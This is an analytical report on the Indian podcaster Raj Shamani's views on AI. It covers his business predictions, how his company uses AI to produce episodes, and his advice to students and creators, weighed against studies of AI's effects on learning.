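# Raj Shamani's views on AI: opportunity, worries and advice to young Indians

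## Who Raj Shamani is and how his podcast first dealt with AI

Raj Shamani, born in 1997, is an Indian entrepreneur and podcaster. He hosts *Figuring Out*, an interview show about business, careers and self-improvement, which became YouTube's most-subscribed podcast in November 2026. Most of its subscribers live in India, and he speaks mainly to ambitious young people. He approaches artificial intelligence (AI) as a businessman who uses it in his own company. His statements about it are spread across interviews, press remarks and one talk at a government summit, and are mixed with the opinions of his guests, some of whom run AI companies.

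### From dishwashing liquid to podcasting

Shamani started work at 16, when his father had a health scare and needed help with the family's chemical-trading business in Indore, a city in central India. According to *He started a podcast to meet billionaires*, a *Fortune* profile (Sataua, 2026), he learned to make dishwashing liquid from YouTube videos, sold it door to door, and later developed his own cleaning product, Jadugar Drop. In 2015 the family merged that venture with the trading business to form Shamani Industries, which makes and distributes household cleaning products (Sataua, 2026).

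From there he moved into public speaking and online content. His first two podcasts failed, one after a few days and the other because he could not find guests. He launched his third, *Figuring Out*, in December 2020, recording in his bedroom in Indore with a blanket over his head to stop the echo. (Some outlets date the show to 2021.) He had no capital or contacts, and he hoped to learn how to build a business by interviewing successful people. "Initially it was selfish, I just wanted to learn," he told Sataua.

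This history may influence how he sees AI. He learned his first trade from free videos and built his second on conversations with people he could not otherwise have met, so he might well see a cheap, widely available tool as an opportunity before he sees it as a threat. That is a guess about his temperament, though, and his recorded remarks are better evidence.

### The audience in November 2026

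*Bartlett's crown snatched* (2026), an item in the daily podcast-industry newsletter Podnews, reported that *Figuring Out* had 22.1 million YouTube subscribers on 13 November. *The Diary of a CEO*, hosted by the British businessman Steven Bartlett, had 21.9 million, and *The Joe Rogan Experience*, hosted by the American comedian and commentator, had 21.1 million. Bartlett had overtaken Rogan earlier that month.

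*Figuring Out with Raj Shamani becomes first podcast in the world* (2026), a press release from Shamani's side carried by Podnews the same day, reports 8 million new subscribers in 2026, so the channel began the year with about 14 million. It also reports 1.4 billion views a month across all platforms and puts the share of subscribers outside India at 22%. If that share is right, about 17 million of his subscribers are in India. Shamani told Sataua that the foreign share of his audience had once been roughly 3%.

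By the end of the month the reported figure was 23 million. Boykin-Patterson (2026), in *Joe Rogan Dethroned on YouTube by Podcaster Half His Age*, gave that number on 1 December, with Bartlett at 22.3 million and Rogan at 21.2 million. Inquisitr's *Raj Shamani's Figuring Out passes Joe Rogan as YouTube's most-subscribed podcast* (2026) dates the 23 million to 30 November, but at third hand: the site took it from The Blast, which had taken it from the business magazine *Inc.*

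These subscriber counts do not show how many people watch. Shamani does not lead on other measures. Edison Research's survey of podcast listening still ranks Rogan first in the United States, and YouTube's 2026 ranking, which uses only American watch time, puts *The MeidasTouch Podcast* first and Rogan second. However, American rankings are a poor guide to Shamani's reach among young Indians. His Indian subscriber count is more relevant, but the published figures are not broken down by age.

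### Telling his views from his guests'

Shamani's own opinions are hard to infer from his interviews because most of the opinions in an episode come from his guests. His company found that viewers were more likely to leave when he spoke more than his guest in the first seven minutes, so he opens with a short question and lets the guest take over.

This report counts a statement as Shamani's view when he says it in his own voice, whether in a direct quotation or in a remark that a reporter attributes to him. His questions to guests show what he thought worth asking, but not how he would answer them. Episode titles, show notes and chapter headings are written to attract an audience, so the report doesn't count them as his views, and it attributes guests' answers to the guests. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on the show in late 2026 that India had overtaken the United States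 as ChatGPT's largest market. The report treats that claim as Altman's, even though Shamani's press release repeats it.

Shamani's interviews are an imperfect guide to what he believes. His questions are not purely his own, because by 2026 his staff were using AI to prepare roughly a hundred suggestions for each interview. And although he can fairly be held responsible for what he broadcasts, letting a guest's claim pass is poor evidence that he agrees with it. In June 2025 he published a four-hour conversation with Vijay Mallya, a businessman wanted by the Indian authorities on fraud charges, and commentators complained that he had not challenged Mallya's story enough. Earlier that year Shamani agreed before the Delhi High Court to cut a guest's disparaging claims about Dettol, the antiseptic brand, from an episode.

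### Two early episodes on AI

*Figuring Out* took up AI in episode 52, which came out on 2 September 2022, almost three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The guest was Srikanth Velamakanni, co-founder and group chief executive of Fractal, which sells AI and data analysis to large corporations. The episode's title includes warnings about lost jobs and AI ruling the world.

The contents look much calmer, although the first discussion topic in Figuring Out's episode notes is worded as if mass job loss were settled: "How AI will replace all the jobs and to fight that?" The chapter on the same subject has a more open heading, "Is AI or technology eating all our jobs?", and takes up about five minutes of a roughly 73-minute conversation. The next chapter, on how to learn about AI, lasts seven minutes. A longer section of twelve and a half minutes covers the risks that technology poses to the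 world, and AI may well come up there too, though the heading does not mention it.

Much of the rest is careers advice. Velamakanni and Shamani discuss the mistakes students make in placements (the campus recruitment rounds where many Indian graduates find their first job), the three industries most worth entering, how to tell whether an employer will offer growth, how to build a business around a problem, and which industry will next make people rich. Other chapters cover behavioural economics, Indian consumers and three books everyone should read. AI thus first came up on the show as one topic in a conversation about getting a good job, though the episode's packaging gave it more prominence. Velamakanni also had a commercial interest in AI, since his company makes its money by persuading other companies to adopt it.

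Episode 100 followed on 24 June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release. Shamani's guest was Rajiv Makhni, an Indian technology journalist, and the title was "Scared of AI? Watch This Podcast". It was aimed at people who already had the fear that the first title had stoked, and it suggested that the episode would offer some relief.

Under the rule above, neither title is evidence of what Shamani thought, so neither should be quoted as his prediction that AI will take everyone's job or as his assurance that it will not. Together they suggest that he or his staff believed, in 2022 and 2023, that anxiety about AI would bring in viewers. What he said in the two conversations has to come from the recordings, since the titles and chapter lists don't quote anyone.

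### His own remarks from 2023 to 2025

The available record for these years is thin. The most useful source is Shamani's interview with Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, of which The Singju Post (2025) published a transcript dated 29 March 2025. Shamani introduces the episode by asking viewers to watch it as if they were a 20-year-old sitting opposite Gates. He asks his questions partly on behalf of that imagined viewer, which is another reason not to treat them as his opinions.

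Gates is the first to bring up AI, when Shamani asks what he would start from zero in India today and he replies that he would probably found an AI company. Shamani then asks whether there is still room to build something as significant as Microsoft, or whether "it's pretty late". Gates answers guardedly that it has become tougher to get out in front, and that "two or three out of 10,000" new companies will succeed spectacularly with AI.

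Later Shamani asks whether Gates fears anything. Gates puts shaping AI properly at the top of a short list that also includes pandemics, nuclear war, bioterrorism and climate change. He adds that AI will be smarter than humans and is "definitely new territory". Shamani does not follow up on this. He asks next whether Gates has any personal fear, and the talk turns to ageing. The interview therefore contains nothing from Shamani on the dangers of AI, though a single missed follow-up in a wide-ranging conversation may not mean much.

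Shamani is more persistent about learning. He asks what young people should start to study today, and suggests "AI itself?" Gates largely declines the suggestion. He says only a small group with a mathematical bent will have the chance to work on new training methods, while everybody should use AI and apply it in the areas that excite them. Shamani sums this up as advice to learn about such an area and "try to make a bridge between AI and that industry", and Gates agrees.

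That line is the closest Shamani comes in the interview to a statement about AI, and it restates what Gates had just told him. At most the wording is his, since Gates had spoken of areas of interest and creative work, and Shamani spoke of an industry. He says something more clearly his own a moment later, when Gates recalls reading the encyclopedia in a library as a boy. Shamani answers for his generation, "We get fidgety if we don't get an answer in three seconds." He is talking about the internet and digital life in general, not AI, but he returned to the subject of attention in 2026.

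In the spring of 2025, Shamani asked about AI as a business opportunity and as something to learn. He did not ask about jobs, which had been the lead topic in how episode 52 was presented. It is difficult to say how typical this was. The show had reached episode 583 by the Altman interview of November 2026, nearly five hundred episodes after the one with Makhni, and it had also put out many clips and posts. A search through these would probably turn up more of his own remarks.

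### The talk at the India AI Impact Summit

Shamani is first known to have set out his own views on AI at any length in February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The Indian government hosted the summit, the fourth in an international series that began in Britain in 2023. *Scaling the summit* (2026), a retrospective in the Indian Institute of Technology Madras magazine Shaastra, calls it the largest of the four, with more than 500,000 visits over six days from 16 February. Altman spoke there, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance Industries.

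Shamani's session, "AI is Your New Teammate", was one of more than 500 at Bharat Mandapam, the convention centre that hosted the summit, and the programme listed over 3,250 speakers. The Pioneer's *AI summit showcases inclusive vision* (2026), a newspaper round-up of the opening, contrasts his session with the policy panels. At one panel, Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, warned that a few countries and languages dominate the most important AI models. Shamani instead gave his audience practical recommendations of AI tools, and The Pioneer describes the room as lively and engaged.

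The talk was probably on 16 February, the summit's opening day. The trade publication exchange4media (2026) published an item about it at 8:48 a.m. on 17 February.

At least three outlets reported the session, which is known mostly through their paraphrase. The summary in exchange4media, which covers advertising and media, focuses on how central AI had become to Shamani's workflow and everyday decisions. The Pioneer gives more space to his predictions for entrepreneurs and for India. Its account is short and admiring, and all but two of his phrases are in the reporter's words. Such a paraphrase is good evidence of the position he took but weaker evidence of how firmly he took it. For example, The Pioneer reports him arguing that early adopters will "definitely" gain an edge, but "definitely" may be his word or the reporter's.

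## AI as a business opportunity, and how his company uses it

In his summit talk, Shamani predicted that AI would produce "solo unicorns", billion-dollar companies run by one person with the help of AI. He also thought India could become the world's largest "second-order beneficiary" of AI, his term for someone who gains by building on a basic technology that others made. Reporters paraphrased his reasoning, so their accounts may omit some of it.

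### Solo unicorns

Investors call a start-up a unicorn when it is worth at least a billion dollars. Companies usually need a lot of employees to get that big, because more customers mean more code, more invoices and more complaints to answer. Shamani argued that AI can change this. If it can handle design, operations and execution, a company can serve more customers without hiring more staff, and one founder could in principle build a unicorn alone.

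The Pioneer describes the prediction more loosely, as individuals "running highly automated ventures at scale", with no valuation or date. That version had largely come true by the time Shamani spoke. The billion-dollar version is much bolder, but nobody can prove it wrong because it has no deadline.

Others had raised the idea of a one-person billion-dollar company before Shamani. Altman said he and other technology executives had a betting pool on the year the first one would appear, in an interview with Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian that was widely covered in early 2024. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed 2026. Both men sell the AI that such a founder would need, which is a reason to discount their confidence somewhat.

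The best evidence on one-person companies comes from the payments firm Stripe, which can see the revenue of businesses that use it. 凤凰网科技's *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, gives Stripe's findings. Thousands of one-person businesses on its platform take in more than $1 million, and their number doubled between 2023 and 2025. The number taking in more than $10 million tripled.

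One of the founders in the same report is close to what Shamani had in mind. Ben Broca, who works from his living room in California, started a company in December 2025 that sells AI tools to entrepreneurs. Within months he had 10,000 paying customers and was on course for $10 million in revenue in 2026. AI handles his email, customer questions, sign-ups and refunds, and helps write and debug the code. He has raised $30 million and has no employees. Even so, his company would have to be worth 100 times its expected revenue to be a unicorn.

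Press coverage in late 2026 was often more modest than the prediction. The headline of International Business Times' November article, *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026), refers to a company a thousandth the size of a unicorn. It is hard to say whether a true solo unicorn existed by December 2026, because private companies don't have to publish their valuations and founders who rely on contractors may still describe their companies as "one person". The evidence above is solid only for one-person companies with revenues in the millions.

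AI seems to be helping some companies reach a billion-dollar valuation sooner. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI is supercharging the timeline from founding to unicorn status*, one in five European start-ups now get there within two years (presumably one in five of those that become unicorns, since most start-ups never do). But this finding is about speed, and a company can grow quickly while hiring hundreds of people.

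If one person can build a business cheaply with AI, others can copy it cheaply too, and investors will not pay a billion dollars for profits that a rival can compete away. Troy Johnston, who runs an AI-assisted business alone in Florida, told the *Journal* he worries about this. He used AI to write an app that helps people make the most of their credit-card benefits, and it earns him about $3,000 a month. A solo unicorn would need protection from imitators, such as a patent, a loyal audience or data that nobody else has. Design, operations and execution, which Shamani expects AI to take over, do not provide that protection.

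In podcasting, a loyal audience can provide that protection. Fortune (2026) described the business behind David Senra's *Founders* podcast as having one employee, and reported past offers that valued it at more than $50 million. That is far below the $1 billion valuation of a unicorn, but still a lot for a company with one employee. Figuring Out Media, the company behind Shamani's show, has nearly 200 employees, so it better fits another of his claims, that AI leads teams to attempt more.

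### India as a second-order beneficiary

In his second prediction, Shamani argued that India can gain from AI even though the leading models come mostly from American and Chinese companies. He compared India to Netflix, which built a very large business on the internet without inventing it. He added that India has skipped stages of technology before, as with digital payments, where many Indians went from cash to paying by phone without ever owning a credit card. By the same argument, India could skip the expensive stage of developing the most advanced models and go straight to selling products and services that use them.

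Others at the summit held similar views, including the investor Bejul Somaia. According to dig.watch's *Keynote-Bejul Somaia*, he said the main opportunity lay in applications suited to Indian languages, ways of working, culture and regulations. As a precedent, he said that only a few per cent of Indians were online in 2008, but within 15 years the country had the world's third-largest digital economy.

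Both of Shamani's comparisons have weaknesses. Nobody owns the internet's basic standards or charges Netflix each time it uses them, whereas AI companies own their models and usually charge by the amount of use. Still, Netflix rents computing from Amazon, which runs a competing streaming service, and has prospered, so a company can succeed while depending on a powerful supplier. Netflix is also an American company that built on a largely American invention, so while its success shows that a firm can get rich using someone else's technology, it doesn't show that a country can get rich using another country's.

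The payments example is even weaker. Most Indian phone payments go through the Unified Payments Interface, an Indian system run by a body that the country's central bank and other banks set up. India skipped the credit card by building the underlying system itself, which is nearly the opposite of what Shamani recommended for AI.

Emergent, an Indian company that has tried his approach, is a better test. It lets people make software by describing what they want in ordinary words. It did not train a large model of its own, and its product runs on other companies' models. According to activatesignal's newsletter *3 Takeaways From the IndiaAI Summit*, Emergent passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue (its current subscription income projected over a year) within eight months. Slack, the workplace messaging service, took about two years. More than 6 million people in over 190 countries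 had used Emergent to create more than 7 million applications. Most of its engineers work in Bengaluru.

This is strong evidence for the modest version of Shamani's claim, that a team in India can build a product on foreign models and sell it worldwide. It supports Somaia's version less, because about 70% of Emergent's revenue comes from the United States and Europe, where knowledge of Indian languages and regulations cannot explain much of its success.

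Emergent's $100 million in revenue could come with a large profit or a large loss. A company that resells a model's work has to pay the model's owner every time a customer uses the product, and the bill can be larger than the customer's fee. This happened to Broca, who lost money on many of his customers because of what he paid Anthropic to use its Claude models. Emergent may control its costs much better.

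The companies that own AI models were already earning well from India when Shamani spoke. Fortune (2026) reported during the summit that India had become the second-largest market for Claude and Anthropic's annualised revenue there had doubled since October 2025. Model owners can also compete with their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding tools, so Emergent depends on the kind of company that could take its market.

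Some speakers at the summit raised related worries. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, warned that AI could concentrate market power, according to dig.watch's *Leaders’ Plenary*. Mensch has an interest in this argument because Mistral presents itself as an alternative to the American giants. Sampark Foundation's *Vineet Nayar flags data ownership, jobs debate at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that Nayar, the foundation's founder, asked who owns the data, but it doesn't give his argument. One possible argument is that Indian users supply the data that improves AI products, while the profits from those improvements go abroad.

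Competition among models is the best answer to this objection, because owners can charge less when customers can easily switch. Broca moved to free Chinese models when Claude became too expensive, and an Indian company could do the same or use an Indian model. At the summit, Sarvam, a start-up with government support, launched two models it had trained from scratch to work in all 22 of India's officially recognised languages. According to activatesignal, Sarvam did this with about 4,000 specialised chips and a core engineering team of about 15, and its pavilion drew bigger crowds than Google's or OpenAI's. This competition supports Shamani's case, but some of it comes from Indians who chose not to be only second-order beneficiaries.

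Shamani's argument gives good reasons to expect successful Indian AI companies, but it does not establish that India will gain more than anyone else. Emergent's $100 million is about 1/3,500 of the $350 billion that activatesignal gives for India's yearly exports of information-technology services, an industry that has long sold the labour of engineers and support staff. If AI takes over much of that labour, India would need a great many companies of Emergent's size to gain overall. Other countries can also buy access to the same models.

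### How Figuring Out Media makes an episode

Shamani's own company also builds on technology that others made. Sataua reports that in November 2026 its staff used AI well before recording, to study what the audience was interested in, choose topics and vet possible guests. They then used it to prepare a research brief of 30 to 40 pages and about a hundred suggested questions.

Shamani's team is supposed to start with a problem that viewers want solved, and the guest comes second. He told Sataua that the team was competing for "the most valuable question", not the most famous guest. This is slightly surprising from someone who has interviewed Emmanuel Macron and Bill Gates, and famous guests presumably help, but it explains why so much of the AI work goes into topics and questions.

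Shamani conducts the interview himself and says he sets the calculations aside once the cameras are on, when he aims to be "the most human version of myself". He describes the work before and after as "all science". That work still partly shapes the interview, since he goes in with AI-assisted questions and has changed how he opens an interview because of his company's audience data.

After recording a conversation, the team uses dubbing tools and multilingual audio tracks to release it in Hindi, English and Spanish. It also cuts clips for particular countries, regions and American states. The company records about 200 episodes a year and publishes around 150 of them. At 30 to 40 pages each, the briefs for 200 episodes would come to 6,000 to 8,000 pages a year. Having people write all of that would be expensive, and the briefs are probably where AI saves the company the most work.

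Figuring Out Media says its revenue grew by 176% in 2025 and by another 200% so far in 2026. If the second figure holds for the full year, revenue will be about eight times its 2024 level. But the company gave Sataua growth rates, not amounts, and young companies often grow fast from a small base. There is also no breakdown of how much of the growth came from AI, a larger staff or better-known guests.

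### What the company's experiments measure

Ten of the employees work on experiments to find out what makes people click, keep watching and subscribe. They do this with the help of AI agents, which are AI models set up to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

Their most precise published result concerns the request to subscribe. The show gained one subscriber for every 232 views when the request came straight after an episode's trailer, and one for every 537 views without it. The subscription rate was about 2.3 times as high with the request.

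This is a large effect for such a small change, but it reflects the prompt, not what AI contributed. A producer could have run the same test without AI. The company has not published a comparison of the team's work with and without the AI agents, which it would need to show what they add. It also has not said how many episodes or views the test covered, or whether it assigned the prompt at random. If stronger episodes got the prompt, they would explain some of the difference. It is also unclear whether the other viewers saw a prompt later. Sataua describes them as having had no prompt, while Inquisitr says only that there was none at that point.

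Shamani's team also began to end interviews by asking guests what they had personally sacrificed for success, and WhatsApp's share of episode sharing then rose from 13% to about 27%. People mostly use WhatsApp to write to friends and family, so they might well use it to share a guest's confession about a failed marriage or a missed childhood. However, WhatsApp's share would also rise if people shared fewer episodes elsewhere. If sharing elsewhere stayed the same, sharing on WhatsApp must have grown to about two and a half times its earlier level.

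### Dubbing and the audience abroad

AI probably made more difference to the company's reach outside India. The foreign share of Shamani's audience rose from roughly 3% to 22%, which is now almost 5 million subscribers, and he told Sataua about a surprise jump in Australia. He largely credits YouTube's automatic dubbing, which he said allowed the show to "cater to anyone in the world in any language". He made that remark in an interview with *Inc.*, which Inquisitr took from the Daily Mail.

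Dubbing is a plausible cause, because viewers who know no Hindi need it or subtitles to follow a Hindi interview, but it is unlikely to be the only one. Over the same years, Shamani booked more guests with a following abroad, and his staff began making clips for foreign audiences. Some of the new viewers may also be Indians living overseas, which could help explain the audience in Australia. Separating these causes would require knowing how many foreign viewers listen to a dubbed track. Shamani has not given that number or said when the share stood at 3%.

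Dubbing gives him no obvious advantage over other large shows, because YouTube offers it to them too. Podnews' *Bartlett beats Rogan for most subscribed video podcast* (2026) reports that 26% of Steven Bartlett's views are not in English. That figure counts views by language and Shamani's counts subscribers by country, so they can't be compared directly. But both shows reach audiences beyond their first language.

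Shamani himself benefits from AI that he did not build. Google's dubbing system brought him viewers he could hardly have reached otherwise. YouTube normally keeps 45% of the advertising revenue from long videos, so when dubbing brings him a new viewer in Australia, Google earns money too.

### His commercial ties to AI companies

Shamani encourages millions of young people to use AI, but there is no documented case of an AI company paying him for a partnership. The November press release carried by Podnews names two brand partners, the clothing company Levi's and the computer maker ASUS, and reports that he has signed with the talent agency WME. ASUS has some financial interest in the AI boom because it sells laptops designed to run AI features, but it is not an AI developer like OpenAI or Anthropic.

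Shamani could have a paid deal with an AI company that no press release or news report mentions. Podcasters often disclose paid promotions only in the episode or post concerned, and he has published a great many of both. Altman's appearance on the show is not evidence of such a deal, since heads of companies regularly give interviews for publicity.

His investments are better documented. The biography in South Asian Trailblazers' *Raj Shamani* lists him as an angel investor (someone who invests their own money in young companies) in Classplus, GrowthSchool, Wint Wealth and Neko Health, but does not give the size of his stakes. Neko Health is a Swedish company that sells body scans and uses AI to help analyse them, though Shamani's known remarks on AI have little to do with medicine.

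GrowthSchool is more relevant because it sells courses in work skills. *Growth School Comes Out Of Stealth Mode With $5 Mn* (Subramaniam, 2022) reports that Shamani was one of its early mentors and that 80% of those mentors invested in it. Its courses in 2022 included design, digital marketing, cryptocurrency and building software without code. Subramaniam does not list AI among them, but a business that follows demand closely has good reason to teach it now. If Shamani still holds his stake, he stands to gain when young Indians decide they need new skills. He should mention the investment when he gives them advice, though it does not make the advice wrong.

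## Advice to students and creators

Shamani bases his advice to young people on a claim he made in his summit talk, that AI exposes how people already think rather than making them smarter or dumber. People who think hard will question what an AI model produces, while those who already took shortcuts will now copy faster.

This is a paraphrase, and reports of what Shamani said differ. The Pioneer reports that he also argued that AI amplifies the abilities of disciplined and focused thinkers, while the technology magazine Digit includes only his point about what AI exposes. The two versions are compatible if he meant that AI increases what a disciplined person can produce with it but leaves that person's own ability unchanged. Researchers can test that by giving AI to some people at random, then taking it away and checking what everyone has learned.

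### Testing the claim that AI only exposes

Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani, Alp Sungu and colleagues ran such a test with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school, and published it in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with only their notes and textbooks, with an ordinary chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, or with a tutoring version of the same model that gave hints prepared with teachers and withheld the answer. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

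During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than pupils without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the ordinary-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group without AI. The tutor group did about as well as the group without AI, so even the tutor did not clearly improve what pupils could do alone.

The study assigned classes to tools at random, so prior skill or a taste for shortcuts can't easily explain these results. The two chatbots ran on the same model and differed mainly in how they responded, so the way pupils used AI changed what they learned. The main reservation is that the pupils used a 2023 model that often got the problems wrong. A more accurate model might teach better, or pupils might copy from it with even less thought.

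Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic found something similar among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a software library they had never used. The half who had an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the half who worked without one. The AI group also did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

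Among the programmers with AI, those who handed over the work, or kept asking the assistant to fix their errors, averaged below 40% on the quiz. Those who asked about concepts or for explanations of the code averaged 65% or more. This closely resembles Shamani's division between people who question and people who copy. But the programmers chose their own approach, and only a few followed each one. Perhaps the more thoughtful programmers asked better questions, as he would expect, or perhaps asking the questions taught them more.

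Overall, the evidence supports Shamani's view that people get very different results from the same tool, but not his view that the tool leaves them unchanged. In both experiments, people who had an ordinary AI assistant ended up knowing less than similar people without one. But both experiments measured how well people learned particular material over a short period, and neither shows that AI lowers general intelligence.

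Skills that people already have may also fade. The Straits Times (2026) published an opinion piece comparing AI to autopilot. As automation took over most of the flying, some well-trained pilots got too little practice at manual control and struggled to take over when something went wrong. This is an analogy, not a study of AI, but it plausibly explains how a hard-working person could get worse at something.

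Shamani's claim also treats questioning as a matter of character, when it depends heavily on knowledge. Krishnamurthi (2026), a computer scientist who teaches at Brown University and enjoys using AI agents, argues in *Advice to the New College Student in the AI Era* that long practice gives people a sense of what can go wrong, which they need to spot weak or false output. People without it can fail badly and not notice. A diligent first-year student may want to question an answer about contract law but not know where to start. The Turkish pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less.

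### Cognitive endurance and daily practice

Shamani advises students to build what he calls cognitive endurance, the ability to stay with a hard problem for a long time without distraction. He had told Bill Gates in 2025 that his generation gets fidgety without an answer in three seconds, and an AI model can supply one about that quickly. A student used to answers that fast has less reason to struggle with a problem and gets less practice at it.

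Economists use the same term, and there is good evidence from India that children can build this ability. In *Cognitive Endurance as Human Capital* (2025), Christina Brown, Supreet Kaur and colleagues randomly chose some of about 1,600 Indian primary-school pupils to get extra time for sustained mental effort, either on mathematics or on games that required thought but had no academic content. Both groups' performance later declined 22% less during tests than other pupils' did, and their school marks rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations. The experiment involved children and did not involve AI, so it can't show that endurance protects university students from copying. But it suggests that people can train the ability Shamani recommends.

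He also tells students to practise with AI tools every day, learn a new skill every year, treat AI as a teammate and keep the final judgement themselves. Daily practice with AI can work against cognitive endurance, because students don't struggle with the problems they hand to it. Shamani could reply that he wants people to both use AI and build endurance, but then students need to know when to put the AI away, and news reports of his talk don't mention a rule for this. The two experiments suggest trying a problem first, then asking AI for a hint or an explanation.

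Learning a skill every year is sensible if tools and jobs keep changing. But a student who switches skills every year may never learn any of them well enough to judge an AI model's work, and Krishnamurthi would probably put depth first. The advice works better if each new skill builds on the last. For example, an accounting student could learn to analyse data one year and to automate reports the next.

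"Teammate" is a useful word for dividing up work, since people give teammates tasks and check the results. It is less useful for deciding who is responsible, because a human colleague can lose a job or a reputation over a careless mistake, while an AI model has nothing at stake. Shamani's advice to keep the final judgement deals with this, as long as people take the time to use their judgement.

### How he uses AI himself

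Shamani uses AI to research people before he meets them and to look for loopholes in legal documents. He also asks a model to argue why a business idea will fail.

The research habit resembles the way his company prepares for interviews, and almost anyone can copy it. Before a job interview, a student could use AI to find out what the interviewer has worked on, although a model may confuse two people with the same name. The legal habit is riskier. AI can help a reader find a clause that lets the other party raise a price or cancel without notice, but it can also miss such a clause or misstate the law. Even if a model finds no problems, a lawyer should review an important contract before anyone signs it.

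Asking for the case against an idea is probably the best of the three. People who love their own plans tend to ask questions that invite agreement, and AI models often give it. Asking why the plan will fail makes flattery harder.

In an invented example, a student in Indore wants to deliver home-cooked lunches to student hostels. She would charge 100 rupees a meal, pay the cooks 70 of that and hire a rider for 600 rupees a day. She expects 40 orders a day, which would leave 1,200 rupees after paying the cooks and 600 after also paying the rider. She gives an AI model these figures and asks it to make the strongest case that the business will fail.

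In the model's reply, she might read that most hostels already include lunch in their fees, so few residents will pay for it twice. With 15 orders a day, she would have 450 rupees left after paying the cooks, which would not cover the rider, so she would lose 150 rupees a day. She might also read that hostels empty during the holidays and that the cooks could start selling to her customers directly.

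She can't tell from the reply whether the idea is bad, because a model will also produce objections to a good plan if asked. But she can check the objections. She needs 20 orders a day to break even, so she could ask several hostels whether lunch is included and try to sell 20 lunches in advance. If she gave up after reading the objections, or ignored them because she liked the idea, she would not be using the judgement that Shamani tells people to keep.

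### Advice to creators

Shamani advises creators to hold to their values now that AI lets people produce content at scale. His reasoning is probably that a competent video no longer sets a creator apart when anyone can make one cheaply. UNICEF's *Are Content Creators Scared of AI?*, a blog post for young people, gives similar advice, saying that community, authenticity and a distinctive voice will keep an audience.

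Most of this advice predates his summit talk. *Content creator Raj Shamani's journey* (Raj, 2025) reports a session in which Shamani told creators to think 10 to 20 years ahead and care more about lasting value than about one viral video. He compared audience loyalty to sleep, because it takes effort every day. He also said that brands pay creators for four things: views, trust, aspiration and education. He didn't mention AI, but the list helps explain his later advice. AI makes it easy to produce more videos in pursuit of views, but trust still takes years to earn, and a creator can lose it quickly by publishing careless machine-made work.

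His own practice is more mixed. He said in that session that he does not track daily performance, yet his company now has a team for audience experiments. Both can be true if he leaves the numbers to his staff. The company also puts quality ahead of volume by scrapping many of the episodes it records, which is costly. A new creator with no staff or income would find that much harder to do.

"Hold to your values" would also be easier to apply if Shamani said which jobs he thinks a creator should never give to AI. A creator might reasonably use AI for subtitles but not for scripts, or do the reverse. Shamani comes closest to addressing this in his remark to Sataua about being as human as possible on camera.

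### Gen Z, and who can follow the advice

Shamani thinks Gen Z, roughly those born between 1997 and 2012, has an advantage because it sees AI as a friend and does not fear being replaced by it. People who are comfortable with a tool tend to try it more often. His argument may fit India better than the West. In a conversation published by Carnegie India, the interviewer, Adarsh Ranjan, notes that Jaspreet Bindra, who writes about AI and work, has found much more enthusiasm for it in India and China. Ranjan then asks whether that enthusiasm leads to faster adoption, a question that also applies to Shamani's argument.

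Young people are less united about AI than Shamani suggests. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Gen Z Are Lame for Not Worshipping AI*, reports that Altman criticised young jobseekers who were not embracing AI, which suggests that not all of them see it as a friend. Kaufman (2026), in *How AI is Impacting College Students Like Me*, argues that AI puts students who want to spend their college years on intellectual exploration at a disadvantage. Shamani predicts nearly the opposite, that people who think hard will come out ahead. But a student who spends a week on an essay may get a lower mark than one who generated it in an hour.

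Friendliness towards AI may be a weakness, since people often check a friend's claims less carefully than a stranger's. Krishnamurthi thinks the people who benefit most from AI are often over 40, because they know their fields and have a backlog of things they want to make. He tells students that the purpose of college is "to emerge as close to middle-aged as possible", mentally at least. If he is right, Gen Z's ease with AI will help them less than experience would.

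Shamani also says little about what people need in order to follow his advice. He told Sataua "I can outwork everybody", so it is natural for him to stress discipline. Effort matters, but a student also needs a suitable device, a reliable connection and a good AI model. Cost has become less of a barrier in India, where OpenAI began offering its cheapest paid plan free for a year in November 2025, but such offers are temporary.

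Some of the difference depends on where a student enrols. Kanchwala reports in *Students Using AI As A Shortcut Or Cheating Tool Is Worrisome* that the Indian Institute of Management Ahmedabad, one of the country's most selective business schools, provides AI tools to all its students and staff, while schools are more cautious. The institute's students were already likely to do well. If they also get better tools and guidance, their results will reflect that help as well as how hard they think.

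Language is another barrier. Only about one Indian in ten reported speaking English in the 2011 census, and AI models have generally worked best in English. The summit had a separate session on this problem. Digital India's *Nationwide Momentum in Chip Design as India Prepares Workforce for AI Age* says the session was about access for every citizen, regardless of connectivity, literacy or language. Better models for Indian languages will help, but a student who doesn't read well in any language will still struggle to check a long answer.

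The most important thing missing from Shamani's advice may be good teaching. Teachers helped prepare the hints that kept the Turkish tutor from doing the harm the ordinary chatbot did, and the Indian pupils built endurance because their schools set aside time for it. Brown, Kaur and colleagues also found that poorer children tend to go to schools that give them fewer chances to think for long stretches. In Shamani's terms, a student from such a school may look like someone whose shortcuts AI has exposed, even though the school gave that student little practice at sustained thinking.

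## Job loss, deepfakes and regulation

Shamani tells people who fear for their jobs that AI increases ambition rather than reducing work. The Pioneer reports that at the summit he presented AI as a collaborator, not a competitor. He cites his own company, which he says took on many more projects because AI removed friction.

He presumably uses "friction" to mean the time, money and trouble between having an idea and carrying it out. Making a Spanish version of an interview used to take a translator, voice actors and an editor, so an Indian podcast company would rarely have bothered. A dubbing tool now does it for very little money. Nobody at the company loses a job to the tool, because nobody there was doing that work before.

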